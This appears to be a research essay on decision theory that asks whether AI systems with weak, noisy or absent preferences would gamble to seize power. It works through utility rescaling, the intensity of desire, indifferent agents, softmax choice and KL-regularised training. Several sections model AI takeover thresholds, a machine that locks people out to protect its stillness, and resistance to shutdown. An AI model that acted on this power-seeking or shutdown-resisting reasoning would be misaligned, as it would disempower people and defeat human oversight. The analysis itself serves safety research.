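The experiments are hard to interpret. Most of the studies that Bouyssou and Vansnick review found large differences between a person's utility curve and their intensity curve, and subjects who were asked about the gap attributed it to features peculiar to risk. That supports the view that utility and intensity are distinct. But one study found that the gap was about as large as the gap between two utility curves for the same person, measured with different sets of lottery questions. Bouyssou and Vansnick suspect that such interviews partly construct the preferences they are supposed to describe.

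Dietrich tries to recover intensity from lotteries alone, with the help of two assumptions. The first is that the agent's attitude to risk in welfare is stable. If an even chance of welfare 1 or 2 is as good as a sure 1.4, then an even chance of 2 or 3 must be as good as a sure 2.4. He proves that, for suitably smooth functions, welfare W and utility U must then be related by

U = (e^(ρW) − 1) / ρ

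where ρ is negative for an agent that dislikes risk in welfare and positive for one that likes it. (When ρ is 0, U is equal to W.) His other assumption is that welfare has no upper or lower limit. If utility has a ceiling and welfare doesn't, utility must flatten out as welfare rises, so the agent must dislike risk in welfare, and the height of the ceiling determines how much.

The result is ingenious, but it covers only agents whose utility is unbounded in at least one direction, so it does not apply to an agent with a best and a worst outcome, like the traveller. Someone who doubts that welfare is limitless, or that attitudes to risk are so regular, will also not accept that the lotteries reveal anything more than utility.

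Even if one of these methods worked perfectly, and we learned that the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok was exactly as large for the traveller as the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, we would still not know how large either step was. Comparisons of differences give a scale whose zero and unit are again conventions, so we could divide every intensity by a thousand without changing any comparison. Measuring intensity within one agent can therefore show that some of its preferences are weaker than others, but not that all of them are weak.

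### What makes a desire strong

Perhaps we can find the missing unit by asking what the strength of a desire consists in. In *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, Burdman examines three answers philosophers have given and finds counterexamples to each.

One answer is that a strong desire is one that feels strong. This suits hunger and lust, but people also want things without feeling much. Someone who crosses the street to buy groceries wants to cross it, but it is not clear that wanting to feels like anything. The weaker of two desires can also be the one felt more strongly. Burdman borrows the case of a psychiatrist attracted to a patient. The attraction may be what she feels most intensely, even though her desire to do right and keep her career is stronger. Burdman's own example is his desire to see his daughter again, one of his strongest. While he is confident that he will see her, the desire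 stays in the background as he writes. If he came to doubt it, he would be desperate, but he wouldn't want to see her any more than he did before. Similarly, smokers report stronger cravings when they expect to be able to smoke soon.

A variant is based on the pleasure of getting what one wants or the disappointment of not getting it. Great joy at a promotion can show you that you had wanted it all along. But Burdman says that a friend in a depressive episode may still want you to do well at work, even though they can't feel any joy at your promotion.

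Another answer ties strength to evaluation. If desiring something involves believing that it is good, a strong desire might be one that involves a firm belief. But infants and animals have desires, and they probably lack beliefs about what is good. A depressed man who thinks he deserves nothing good may also strongly want bad things to happen to him. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder avoid these problems by making the evaluation implicit. They hold that to want something is to treat it as a reward, meaning that representing it contributes to the brain signals that drive learning. A strong desire is one whose object counts as a large reward. Burdman accepts this as one possible meaning of strength but objects to making it the essence of strength, partly because the theory seems to imply that nobody ever consciously experiences a desire.

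The most popular view is that a stronger desire has more power to cause attempts to satisfy it. This motivational view is closest to what an outside observer of a machine would care about. But a mathematician may badly want a theorem to be true without being moved to do anything, since nothing she does could make it true. Many of us want world peace and do little about it. The motivational view also suits momentary desires better than lasting ones. A pregnant woman who doesn't usually like strawberries may have a sudden, powerful craving for them, whereas a student who wants to graduate still wants to while she is asleep.

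Burdman adds two dimensions for lasting desires. Persistence is how long a desire endures and how well it resists being undermined. Professional athletes keep wanting to win through years of strict diets, pressure and training that might have put them off. Recurrence is how often a desire comes to mind. Burdman imagines Renata, a teenager who thinks about buying an electric guitar several times a day, compares models and has trouble turning to anything else. Addictive desires are often both persistent and recurrent. Addicted people can usually resist any single urge, and the urges aren't always intense, but they keep coming back. Burdman concludes that strength has at least five dimensions, that none of them is the real one, and that which one matters depends on why we are asking.

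These dimensions of desire affect gambles for power in different ways. Feelings can fade while choices stay the same, as the depressed friend suggests. If every motive weakens by the same proportion, the strongest is still the strongest, so an agent that has to do something will do the same thing. An agent that can do nothing may behave differently, if its weak motives lose out to inertia. How often a desire recurs could affect how many opportunities an agent notices, but not the odds at which it would take one.

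Persistence is more promising. Seizing power may take years, and an agent that expects its goals to change before then will expect its later self to use the power for something else. Success is then worth less by its current goals, which raises its threshold for trying to seize power. But the same expectation could give it a reason to hurry, or to prevent its goals from changing. These effects also depend on a forecast about the agent's future, which its utility for success already takes into account. Two agents with equally short-lived goals could still differ in how intensely they want things now, and we have no scale on which to compare those intensities.

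### Bob and Bob*

The philosopher Robert Williams thinks that such a scale exists, but that choices can't supply it. *Affect, desire and interpretation* starts from a simple theory of what fixes an agent's beliefs and desires. On this theory, an interpretation assigns the agent probabilities and utilities, and it is correct if every choice the agent is disposed to make maximizes expected utility by those assignments.

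On this theory, there is no fact about whether one person wants something more than another person does. Suppose that Ann wants a walk to degree 5 and Bob wants one to degree 3. If we add 3 to all of Bob's utilities, they still fit his choices, but now he wants the walk to degree 6. The theory tests utilities only by whether they fit a person's choices, so it gives no reason to prefer one set to the other. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by a positive number also preserves the fit, so there is no fact about whether the gap between two of his desires is larger than the gap between two of Ann's. Some economists and philosophers accept this as a discovery. Williams takes it as a sign that the theory has left something out, and he constructs a case to show what is missing.

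Williams describes Ann, who on Monday hates walking and hates running slightly less, and her near-double Ann*, who loves walking and loves running even more. During the week Ann's mood darkens until she hates almost everything about as much as running, while Ann*'s mood lifts until she loves almost everything. By Friday their desires form the same pattern, except that all of Ann*'s are higher. Offered a run or an evening of television, both choose the run, Ann because she hates it less and Ann* because she loves it more. We could still tell them apart by asking whether they like television more than they used to. Williams therefore introduces Bob and Bob*, who have had these Friday desires from the start and have no change to report. Bob hates most things and Bob* loves them, yet Williams finds it plausible that they would make corresponding choices in every situation.

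Bob's desires differ in strength from Bob*'s by a constant, so the gaps between one desire and another are the same size for both agents. An agent that wanted everything faintly would have smaller gaps, as if each of Bob*'s desires were a thousandth as strong. It would still make the same choices as Bob*, as Bob does. If Williams can find the fact that distinguishes Bob from Bob*, that fact may also distinguish the faint agent from Bob*.

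His earlier work suggested that such facts could come from the reasonableness of the desires themselves. A person who slightly prefers granary bread to white shouldn't care about that difference as much as about the difference between sitting in a warm room and being tortured to death. If we interpret people as being as reasonable as possible, we get a scale for the strength of their desires. But Bob and Bob* have had the same evidence and their choices have led to the same results, so the same desires would be reasonable for both. The method therefore gives them equally strong desires, although by hypothesis the strength of their desires differs.

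Williams argues that Bob and Bob* differ in how things feel to them, since Bob's life is full of displeasure and Bob*'s is full of pleasure. Following the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, he takes feelings to vary in how pleasant or unpleasant they are and in how agitated or calm they are. He assumes that everyone's feelings can be placed on these same two dimensions, so different people's feelings are comparable even when they are about different things. He then links feeling to desire with a norm. You ought to be such that, if believing something gives you pleasure or displeasure of a certain strength, you desire that thing for its own sake, positively or negatively, to the same strength.

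The norm requires feelings and desires to match, but it doesn't specify which should change when they don't. Someone who enjoys the suffering of others should stop enjoying it rather than start wanting more of it. People who wince at honest criticism they asked for have a similar mismatch, and Williams would say they should relax rather than want the criticism less. The interpreter looks for the desires that make an agent's choices, beliefs and feelings fit together best, even if other desires would be more reasonable. Bob*'s pleasures fit only high desires, so the interpreter assigns high desires to him and low ones to Bob.

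Williams considers a woman who devotes her life to fighting climate change but gets angrier about someone jumping a queue than about climate change. He explains this partly by saying that the queue-jumper agitates her more, and that agitation is a separate dimension from displeasure. He attributes the rest to irrationality, because her feelings don't match what she wants. That seems a fair description of one isolated feeling.

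The case is harder when all of an agent's feelings are out of line. Suppose Bob* goes numb, so that his pleasures and pains shrink to a thousandth of their former strength while his choices stay the same. On Williams's account, the best interpretation shrinks his desires as well, which makes him an agent that wants everything faintly. Burdman's remark about the depressed friend suggests otherwise. The friend feels no joy but hasn't stopped wanting you to do well, and it would be odd to say that the friend now wants it a thousandth as much. Williams's norm permits such mismatches, but his method of interpretation is to look for desires that remove them, and when the numbness is uniform, such desires can always be found.

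The account also depends on feelings. If an agent has none, the interpreter has no feelings to match with its desires and can assign desires only by how reasonable they are. The interpreter would then assign the same desires to two unfeeling machines with the same choices and evidence. If machines do feel, their feelings may not lie in the same space as ours, and Williams's assumption that human feelings are comparable wouldn't help us compare theirs with ours.

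### Putting everyone on the same scale

Economists who need to compare people often avoid these questions by stipulating a scale. A common rule sets every agent's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1. Williams mentions a version of it in a footnote and rejects it, because it would give Ann and Ann* the same desires on Friday. The rule also removes the difference between an ordinary traveller and an agent that supposedly wants everything faintly. If the traveller's intensities for the three cities are 0, 0.75 and 1, and the other agent's are 0, 0.00075 and 0.001, the rule gives both agents 0, 0.75 and 1.

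| Rule | Ordinary traveller | Faint traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Intensities before rescaling | 0, 0.75, 1 | 0, 0.00075, 0.001 |
| Worst outcome 0, best outcome 1 | 0, 0.75, 1 | 0, 0.75, 1 |
| Worst outcome 0, standard deviation 1 | 0, 1.77, 2.35 | 0, 1.77, 2.35 |

The last row equalises variance, which measures how widely an agent's numbers are spread around their average, here with the three cities weighted equally. This rule is less sensitive to a single extreme outcome than the range rule, but it still hides the faint agent's weaker desires. That agent's intensities have a thousandth of the spread, so the rule multiplies them by a thousand. Neither rule can show that one agent wants things less than another overall, because each makes the overall strength of their desires equal by definition.

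That may be acceptable in a voting system, where the aim is to give everyone an equal say, but it is not evidence that faint desires don't exist. Gerasimou's own, purely ordinal version maps everyone's gaps onto the same run of whole numbers, and he acknowledges that reading the results as comparisons between people requires an additional assumption of equal weighting. Dietrich sets welfare to 0 and the effect of small changes to 1 at some reference point, such as the poverty line. He warns that using this to compare people treats them as alike at that point.

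The rules also exclude extremely strong preferences. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss the possibility of digital minds with superhumanly strong preferences. If such minds are possible, a scale that assigns every agent the same range will hide how strong their preferences are, just as it hides how weak other agents' preferences are.

Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* avoids this defect by measuring happiness in units of the smallest increase a person can perceive, an idea from the economist Francis Edgeworth. An agent that could distinguish only three levels of happiness between its worst outcome and its best would have a shorter scale than one that could distinguish three hundred. But this unit again measures feeling, and we would have to assume that one agent's barely perceptible improvement matters as much as another's.

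### Faint desires and the threshold

Even if Williams or Ng has found a real unit for strength of desire, an AI that wants everything a thousandth as much as a human with the same preferences between lotteries would have the same threshold probability as the human. If the human would gamble for power at any chance of success above 75 per cent, so would the AI. The AI would feel less elation if it won and less regret if it lost, but that would not reduce the harm to the people it disempowered.

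Someone might object that fainter desires would change an agent's bets, because intensity, if it is real, may help to produce the agent's attitude to gambles. Dietrich's formula lets us work out how the bets would change. Suppose an agent's present situation is midway in intensity between the results of a failed and a successful bid for power, and the agent dislikes risk enough to have a threshold of 0.75. Now suppose all its intensities shrink by the same factor, while ρ, its attitude to a given amount of risk in intensity, stays the same.

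| Intensities, as a share of the original | Threshold probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 0.63 |
| 1/10 | 0.53 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.50 |

As the stakes shrink, a risk-averse agent has less to be cautious about, so its threshold falls until it behaves as if it were neutral to risk. Similarly, someone who would never bet their house on a coin toss will happily bet a penny. If an agent enjoys risk, its threshold rises instead, for example from 0.25 towards 0.5.

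The calculation assumes that an agent's caution stays fixed as its desires weaken. If its aversion to risk instead grew a thousandfold as its desires shrank to a thousandth of their strength, it would take the same bets as before. Weaker desires don't make a cautious agent safer in either case, and if its caution stays fixed, it will gamble for power at worse odds than it would have accepted when its desires were stronger.

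## Having no preferences at all

However faint an agent's desires become, they still rank its options. An agent with no desires at all would rank nothing above anything else, and expected-utility theory can describe it exactly. Its utility function is constant, meaning that every outcome has the same number. If that number is c, the expected utility of any lottery is

Σ pᵢ·c = c

because the probabilities sum to one. The agent is indifferent between all lotteries. Rescaling turns c into a·c + b, which is just another constant, so no choice of units can make this agent look as if it wanted something. "Small utilities" turned out to mean nothing, but "constant utilities" describes a real property of an agent.

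The indifferent agent satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, since it has no strict preferences that could conflict. Leonard Savage's theory derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences, and it excludes the indifferent agent with an axiom requiring the agent to prefer at least one option to another. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call this axiom "simply a non-triviality requirement", but the theory needs it to derive probabilities. If someone would rather win a prize if it rains than if it snows, they presumably think rain is more likely. Someone who doesn't care about any prize will take either bet, so we can't learn from their bets what weather they expect.

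The indifferent agent never gains from having more options. The best and worst lotteries in any situation are both worth c, which is why Proposition 2 needs its exception for constant functions. The condition for gambling on power becomes p·c + (1 − p)·c > c, which is false for every p. But the agent never prefers to decline the gamble either, so it has no reason to seek power or to avoid it. We also couldn't deter it with a threat or buy its cooperation, as Forethought proposes to do with other AIs, because it wouldn't prefer any outcome to another.

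### The break at zero

Suppose we multiply the traveller's utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff by smaller and smaller numbers. The last column of the table gives the threshold for giving up a sure trip to Bangkok for a gamble on Cardiff.

| Multiplier | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1/1,000 | 0 | 0.00075 | 0.001 | 0.75 |
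| 1/1,000,000,000 | 0 | 0.00000000075 | 0.000000001 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None (0 ÷ 0) |

Multiplying an agent's utilities by a positive number closer to zero brings them closer to those of an indifferent agent, but it doesn't change the agent's choices. When the multiplier reaches zero, all options have the same utility, and the agent has no preference among them.

The same jump appears in a measure of goal-directedness proposed by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They ask how much better we can predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues a certain goal, more or less competently, than by supposing that it acts at random. In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. It scores 0.19, where a mouse that moves at random scores 0 and one that always gets the cheese scores 0.69. They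 prove that the score stays the same if we multiply the utilities by any number except zero. (Even a negative number is allowed, because they count a mouse that reliably avoids cheese as goal-directed too.)

If the cheese is worth nothing to the mouse, getting it is no better than missing it. Assuming that the mouse maximises utility then predicts its behaviour no better than chance, so its score is 0 by the paper's definition. The score is still 0.19 when the cheese is worth a billionth of a unit, so weakening a desire by shrinking its utility does not bring the mouse closer to having no desires.

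### Breaking ties

When every option has the same expected utility, the theory doesn't determine which one the agent will take. Tarsney's agents pick at random, but an agent could also take the first option in a list or repeat what it did last time.

Philosophers call this picking, as opposed to choosing. Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* credits the distinction to Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, who say that we choose only when differences in our preferences determine what we take. A shopper who wants soup and faces a shelf of identical tins just picks one. According to *The Concept of Picking*, an agent in this position relies on a causal process that has nothing to do with reasons. The shopper still has a reason to take one of the tins, but an agent with a constant utility function has no reason even for that, so every selection it makes is a case of picking.

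Some economists deny that an agent can choose between actions if it is indifferent between their outcomes. If they were right, an agent with no preferences couldn't act at all. *Choice and Indifference* (2010) objects that this view can't account for decisions in which several actions are equally good, and such decisions seem common.

The danger posed by an indifferent agent depends on how it breaks ties. Suppose that seizing power takes twenty steps, and that at each step only one of four available actions continues the attempt. An agent that picks at random has about a one in a trillion chance of completing all twenty. It might take the first step by chance, but it has no reason to then take the second. If it instead breaks ties by copying its most ambitious neighbour, it could go a long way towards seizing power without caring whether it succeeds.

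Now give the agent one very slight preference. It would rather a certain lamp were on than off, by a millionth of a unit, and is indifferent to everything else. Since nothing opposes this preference, it settles every choice that affects the lamp. The agent will take a 90.1 per cent chance of light over a 90 per cent chance, whatever the difference costs anyone else. Suppose that the lamp has a 90 per cent chance of staying on as things are, that power would raise this to 99 per cent, and that after a failed bid for power the lamp would certainly be off. The threshold is 0.9 / 0.99, or about 0.91, just as it would be for an agent that valued the light at a million units. (A slight preference may count for much less in an agent that also has larger ones.)

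Exact indifference is fragile. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls it a knife edge when discussing machines that might resist shutdown. If a machine has complete preferences and is indifferent between a short life and a long one, then, under some mild-looking conditions, any small improvement to the long life makes the machine prefer it, and it might then resist shutdown. An engineer who wanted a machine to be indifferent to everything would have to make it exactly indifferent between every pair of outcomes.

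### Does it count as an agent?

Tarsney excludes constant utility functions because a system with one seems to have no final goals, and so not to be an agent. If there are three outcomes, each with a utility between 0 and 1, the possible utility functions fill a cube, and the constant ones form the diagonal on which all three utilities are equal. Because a line has no volume, a probability distribution spread smoothly over the cube would give the diagonal probability zero. But Tarsney's other assumptions also allow distributions that give it positive probability, so he has to rule those out separately. In a footnote he considers calling constant utility functions impossible, but his proofs don't need that.

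Tarsney claims that a system with no preferences at all isn't an agent. What MacDermott and colleagues call the standard theory of agency defines agency as the capacity for intentional action, which we can explain by mental states such as goals. Someone who loses interest in everything for an afternoon still has that capacity, and so is still an agent. A machine that had never wanted anything, and never could, supports Tarsney's claim better, because we couldn't explain anything it did by what it wanted.

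A machine with no preferences might still be intelligent. It could forecast the weather accurately and know how to break into a bank, without this knowledge affecting what it did. People might be able to build such a machine even if it doesn't qualify as an agent.

Excluding indifferent AIs matters little if they are rare, because including them only changes "all" to "nearly all". Suppose that one AI in ten had a constant utility function and broke ties at random, and that every AI could widen its options in every direction without giving anything up. By Proposition 2, all the AIs with preferences would do so. Half of the indifferent ones would too, bringing the total to 95 per cent. Proposition 1 would still hold, since agents that pick at random favour neither option. The exclusion would hide a great deal if most AIs were indifferent, but that is hard to believe, because an indifferent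 AI must assign exactly the same utility to every outcome.

### Indifference and the love of stillness

A machine that sits motionless in a corner may or may not be desireless. It could be indifferent to everything and break ties by doing nothing. It could also prefer stillness to everything else, in which case it might work to protect that stillness.

Suppose a machine has 1,000 days left and values each day of stillness equally. Every day, there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will put it to work for the rest of its life. If it does nothing, it can expect about 99 days of stillness. It could instead spend ten days trying to lock everyone out, which would give it 990 still days if it succeeded and none if it failed. This machine, which wants only to do nothing, would therefore make a bid for power if its chance of success were better than 99 / 990, or one in ten.

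The result depends on exactly what the machine prefers. If it wants never to act of its own accord, even once, it can't gain by acting to protect its record of inaction. It might also welcome being destroyed, since a destroyed agent never acts again. It would then have no need to lock people out, though it might be hard to keep running. But an indifferent machine has no reason to lock people out or to seek its own destruction.

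### A utility function for everything

A machine's behaviour isn't enough to identify its utility function, because too many functions fit. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) points out that a constant utility function fits every possible record of a consumer's purchases. Suppose a shopper buys basket A one week, although basket B is cheaper, and buys B the next week, although A is now cheaper. Someone who always wants a little more of something couldn't be maximising utility both times. In the first week they could have bought B and had money left for extras, so they must like A better than B, but by the same reasoning their second purchase means they must like B better than A. A shopper who is indifferent between all baskets, however, maximises utility with both purchases. Economists can therefore test whether people maximise utility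 only by adding an assumption that excludes total indifference, for example that for any basket there is a slightly different one the shopper would like better.

A similar problem arises in experiments. In *Preference Identification* (2018), Chambers, Echenique and Lambert consider an experimenter who offers someone a series of paired options and looks for a preference that fits the choices. They show that, whatever the person prefers, the experimenter may end up inferring that the person is indifferent between all the options, because choosing an apple over a pear may only mean that the apple is at least as good. The remedy is again an assumption, such as that people never prefer less of everything to more.

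In AI safety, the best-known argument of this kind comes from the researcher Rohin Shah. He observed that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function, even the behaviour of a creature that just twitches. He concluded that we can't infer that a machine has goals just because we can describe it as an expected-utility maximiser. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* recounts his observation but disputes his conclusion. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, shows how to construct such a utility function for any object. The function assigns a utility of 1 to the actual effects of whatever the object does and 0 to any other effects it might have had, so even a stone on a hillside maximises its function perfectly.

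We can describe the stone as wanting nothing, or as wanting exactly what happens and nothing else. Neither description helps us predict where the stone will be tomorrow, because a constant utility function allows every possibility, and we can't apply the recipe until we know what the stone does. The comment accepts Shah's point that such descriptions don't imply goals, but adds that when modelling something as a maximiser is a good idea, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to us. That seems the right standard for the motionless machine. A preference for stillness is worth attributing to it if doing so helps us predict what it will do in new circumstances.

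We could test whether a machine prefers stillness or is indifferent by giving it two buttons. One guarantees it a month undisturbed, and the other gets it carried around the building. A machine that prefers stillness should press the first, and should switch buttons when we swap their effects. An indifferent machine might press neither, press at random, or always press the one on the left, but swapping the effects should not change its behavior. If it presses at random, its chance of getting the quiet month twenty times in a row is about one in a million. It might also have a tie-breaking rule that picks the quiet month after every swap, even when it has to give something up to get it. Under Thornley's definition, an agent prefers whatever it would reliably choose, so this rule would count as a preference.

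A machine that presses neither button is harder to interpret, since it may be unable to press them. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a stone that craves cheese. It can't move, so its best behaviour looks like random behaviour. They also imagine a mouse that collects black holes and falls into one whichever way it turns. Before we conclude anything from the machine's inaction, we need to know that it can press the buttons and understands what they do. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a similar proposal, which measures a system's capabilities and then its willingness to use them.

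They doubt that even this would give an objective answer, because a goal can always be specified more finely. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The machine's preference for stillness raises similar questions, but we don't need to answer them all to learn whether it will defend itself against being moved. A more serious worry is that a machine that wants many years of stillness might stay still throughout our test if it expected us to interfere with anything that moved. And no series of tests could establish total indifference, because the machine might always have a preference about something we hadn't thought to test, such as whether a particular lamp is on.

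### Could it be useful?

An agent that is indifferent to everything is also indifferent to whether it does what we ask, so anything useful it does is due to its tie-breaking rule. A simple rule is enough for some tasks. A coin can decide who goes first, and a calculator can give correct answers, although as far as anyone knows neither wants anything. But a machine that runs a business has to get good results in circumstances that nobody foresaw. Its rule would have to pick whichever action led to higher profits, and keep doing so as circumstances changed. The machine would then behave like an agent that wanted profits, and it could gain from power in the same way.

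Thornley's more selective proposal is to train a machine to have preferences between possible lives of the same length, such as a preference for more money in its user's bank account, but none between lives of different lengths. The first kind of preference makes the machine useful, and the lack of the second is meant to stop it from resisting shutdown. This lack of preference differs from indifference, as it can in people. For example, you might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after someone improves the mint with chocolate chips.

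## Agents that choose noisily or hold to a default

A perfect maximiser that prefers light by a millionth of a unit, and cares about nothing else, will do everything it can to keep a lamp on. Most real agents don't follow their preferences so strictly. Someone who prefers one brand of tea may still grab another when in a hurry, and this happens more often when the preference is weaker. The size of a utility difference matters once an agent makes such mistakes, because we can compare it with the size of the mistakes.

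### The softmax rule

A common model of such an agent is the softmax rule. If the better of two options has a utility advantage of d, the agent takes it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−b·d))

The number b is the precision of choice. At b = 0 the agent picks either of two options with equal probability, and as b grows it approaches a perfect maximiser. With more than two options, the chance of taking each one is proportional to exp(b·u), where u is its utility.

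If b is 1 and d is 5, the agent takes the better option 99.3 per cent of the time. If we divide its utilities by a thousand and keep b at 1, d falls to 0.005 and the figure drops to about 50.1 per cent. The agent still ranks the options the same way, but it chooses between them almost at random.

This is consistent with what von Neumann and Morgenstern proved, because the rule contains only the product b·d. Dividing the utilities by a thousand and multiplying b by a thousand leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. "Small utilities" here means utilities that are small compared with the noise in the agent's choices, but someone who sees only the choices can't tell small utilities from low precision. MacDermott and colleagues allow for this in their measure of goal-directedness by fitting the precision to the behaviour. If cheese is worth 1 to their mouse and missing it is worth −1, and the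 mouse goes the right way 80 per cent of the time, the fitted precision is about 0.69. Doubling the utilities halves the fitted precision. Had they fixed the precision at 1, the predicted success rate would have been 88 per cent with the original utilities and 98 per cent with the doubled ones.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one at random by the softmax rule. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, treat the scores as utilities. They show that the draw is equivalent to adding a random shock to each utility and picking the highest total, if the shocks follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. A setting called temperature multiplies the shocks, so the precision is one divided by the temperature.

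The operator usually chooses the temperature. A gap of 0.005 between two tokens' scores barely affects the output at a temperature of 1, but at 0.001 it leads the model to produce the higher-scoring token 99.3 per cent of the time. Changing the temperature can therefore make a model's preferences weak or decisive without changing the model itself.

### Noise and the threshold

Suppose an agent can bid for power, and that a failed bid is worth 0, the present situation 5 and success 10. A perfect maximiser would bid whenever its chance of success was above 50 per cent. The table shows how often a softmax agent, which chooses noisily, would bid at a precision of 1.

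| Chance of success | Utilities of 0, 5 and 10 | The same utilities ÷ 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.2% | 50.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 49.9% |

The agent with weak preferences chooses almost at random, which is very different from abstaining from power. It passes up about half of the good gambles, but it also takes about half of the terrible ones. Its threshold is still 50 per cent, meaning that it gambles more than half the time above that point and less than half the time below it.

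Noise can stop an agent with weak preferences from completing a long plan. Suppose seizing power takes twenty steps, and at each step the agent prefers continuing over giving up by 5 units. It completes the plan 87 per cent of the time. If the preference is a thousandth as strong, it completes the plan about one time in a million. Noise offers no such protection when a single act is enough to seize power, and it would make the agent just as bad at completing any long task that people wanted done.

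### Holding to a default

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which makes it favor some outputs over others. They then commonly train it further with rewards for good answers and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference policy, usually an earlier version of the model.

Let π₀(x) be the probability that the reference policy takes option x, π(x) the probability under the new policy, and r(x) the reward. Training of this kind tries to maximise

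Σ π(x)·r(x) − b′·Σ π(x)·log(π(x)/π₀(x))

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise, and b′ is the weight of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

π*(x) = π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/b′) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

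r(x) = b′·log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + b′·log Z

If we put this into the quantity that training maximises, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

b′·log Z − b′·Σ π(x)·log(π(x)/π*(x))

The first term does not depend on the new policy, π. The sum in the second term is the divergence between π and π*, which is smallest when they are equal. So the best policy is π*, under which the probability of each option is proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/b′). If the reference policy gives every option the same probability, this is the softmax rule again, with precision 1/b′.

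With two options, the odds of choosing one over the other are the reference odds times exp(d/b′), where d is now the difference in reward. The table shows the result for a power-seeking option and one alternative, with b′ set to 1.

| How often the reference policy seeks power | Power has a reward advantage of 0.005 | Advantage of 5 | Disadvantage of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 12.9% | 0.0007% |
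| 50% | 50.1% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 99.9% | 5.7% |

An agent with weak preferences behaves much like its default, the reference policy. If the reference policy seeks power once in a thousand times, the agent will seek it about as often, whereas a strong preference for power would raise the rate to about 13 per cent. If the reference policy seeks power often, so will the agent, and only a strong preference against power would correct this.

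Even a good default may not be enough for a widely used system. A model that had a million opportunities to seek power each day and took one in a thousand of them would seek power a thousand times a day.

An agent whose goal was to maximise this combined quantity would not be an expected-utility agent. An expected-utility agent never does better by randomising between two options than by taking the better one, but the penalty makes some mixture strictly best. The trained model need not have this goal. The penalty applies during training, and the formula describes the habits that training would produce if it worked perfectly.

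### What effort costs fix

Noise is one thing we can compare a utility difference with. Effort is another. Suppose that any attempt to gain power costs the agent c units of utility, whether or not the attempt succeeds. With u(Q), u(S) and u(F) again standing for the utilities of the present situation, success and failure, the condition for gambling becomes

p > (u(Q) − u(F) + c) / (u(S) − u(F))

If failure is worth 0, the present situation 0.5, success 1 and the effort 0.1, the threshold probability of success is 0.6. If the first three utilities shrink to a thousandth of their size and the effort stays at 0.1, the threshold rises to 100.5. No probability can exceed that, so the agent would stay where it is even if success were certain. It won't bid for power whenever the effort outweighs u(S) − u(Q), the most it could gain.

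Weak desire in this sense passes the test that small utilities failed, because the agent's desires are weaker relative to its dislike of effort. If that dislike had shrunk in the same proportion, the threshold would still be 0.6. The dislike of effort can therefore serve as a unit for measuring the agent's desires.

The protection lasts only as long as the attempt to gain power takes a lot of effort, and a more capable machine might find the same attempt easy. Avoiding effort can even be a reason to seek power. If the agent has to put 0.01 units of effort a day into defending its present situation, and success would end that chore, an attempt that takes 0.1 units would save as much effort as it used in ten days.

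### Utilities fitted to noisy answers

Whether language models have preferences that these models of choice can describe is partly an empirical question. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested this on 23 language models using 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving $5,000, receiving a ceramic mug or stopping an attempt to shut the model down. They showed a model two outcomes and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each sampled pair twenty times, ten in each order, because language models often favour an option for its position.

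To turn the answers into utilities, they assumed that each outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. As in the softmax rule, the formula compares a utility difference with an amount of noise, so multiplying every mean and spread by a thousand would change nothing.

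They checked the fitted utilities on pairs they had kept out of the fitting. The utilities correctly predicted which outcome GPT-4o preferred in 92.0 per cent of these pairs, against 50.3 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random. GPT-4o was also decisive, with an average of 90.3 per cent of its answers to a pair favouring the same outcome. (The random model scored 58.7 per cent, which is about what you'd expect from twenty coin tosses, since one side usually comes up more often than the other.)

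Larger models behaved more like the perfect maximisers of decision theory. They were more decisive, had fewer cycles in their preferences, and valued lotteries at closer to the average utility of the prizes. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also made choices that fitted a utility function better, with a correlation of about 0.76.

The models' utilities had little correlation with how much non-coercive power an outcome would give them, and larger models assigned lower utility to outcomes that gave them coercive power. But in toy problems, larger models were better at valuing a situation by where it was likely to lead. An agent that does this can value power as a means to other outcomes without valuing it for its own sake.

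### The same question in other words

In *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, Nottingham reports becoming less convinced that language models have utility functions after spending a year trying to extract them. One reason is Daniel Paleka's distinction between strong and weak preferences. A strong preference survives reasonable changes of context and wording, whereas a weak one is a statistical tendency that appears over many trials but flips under different conditions. A preference can be weak even if the model always gives the same answer to one particular prompt.

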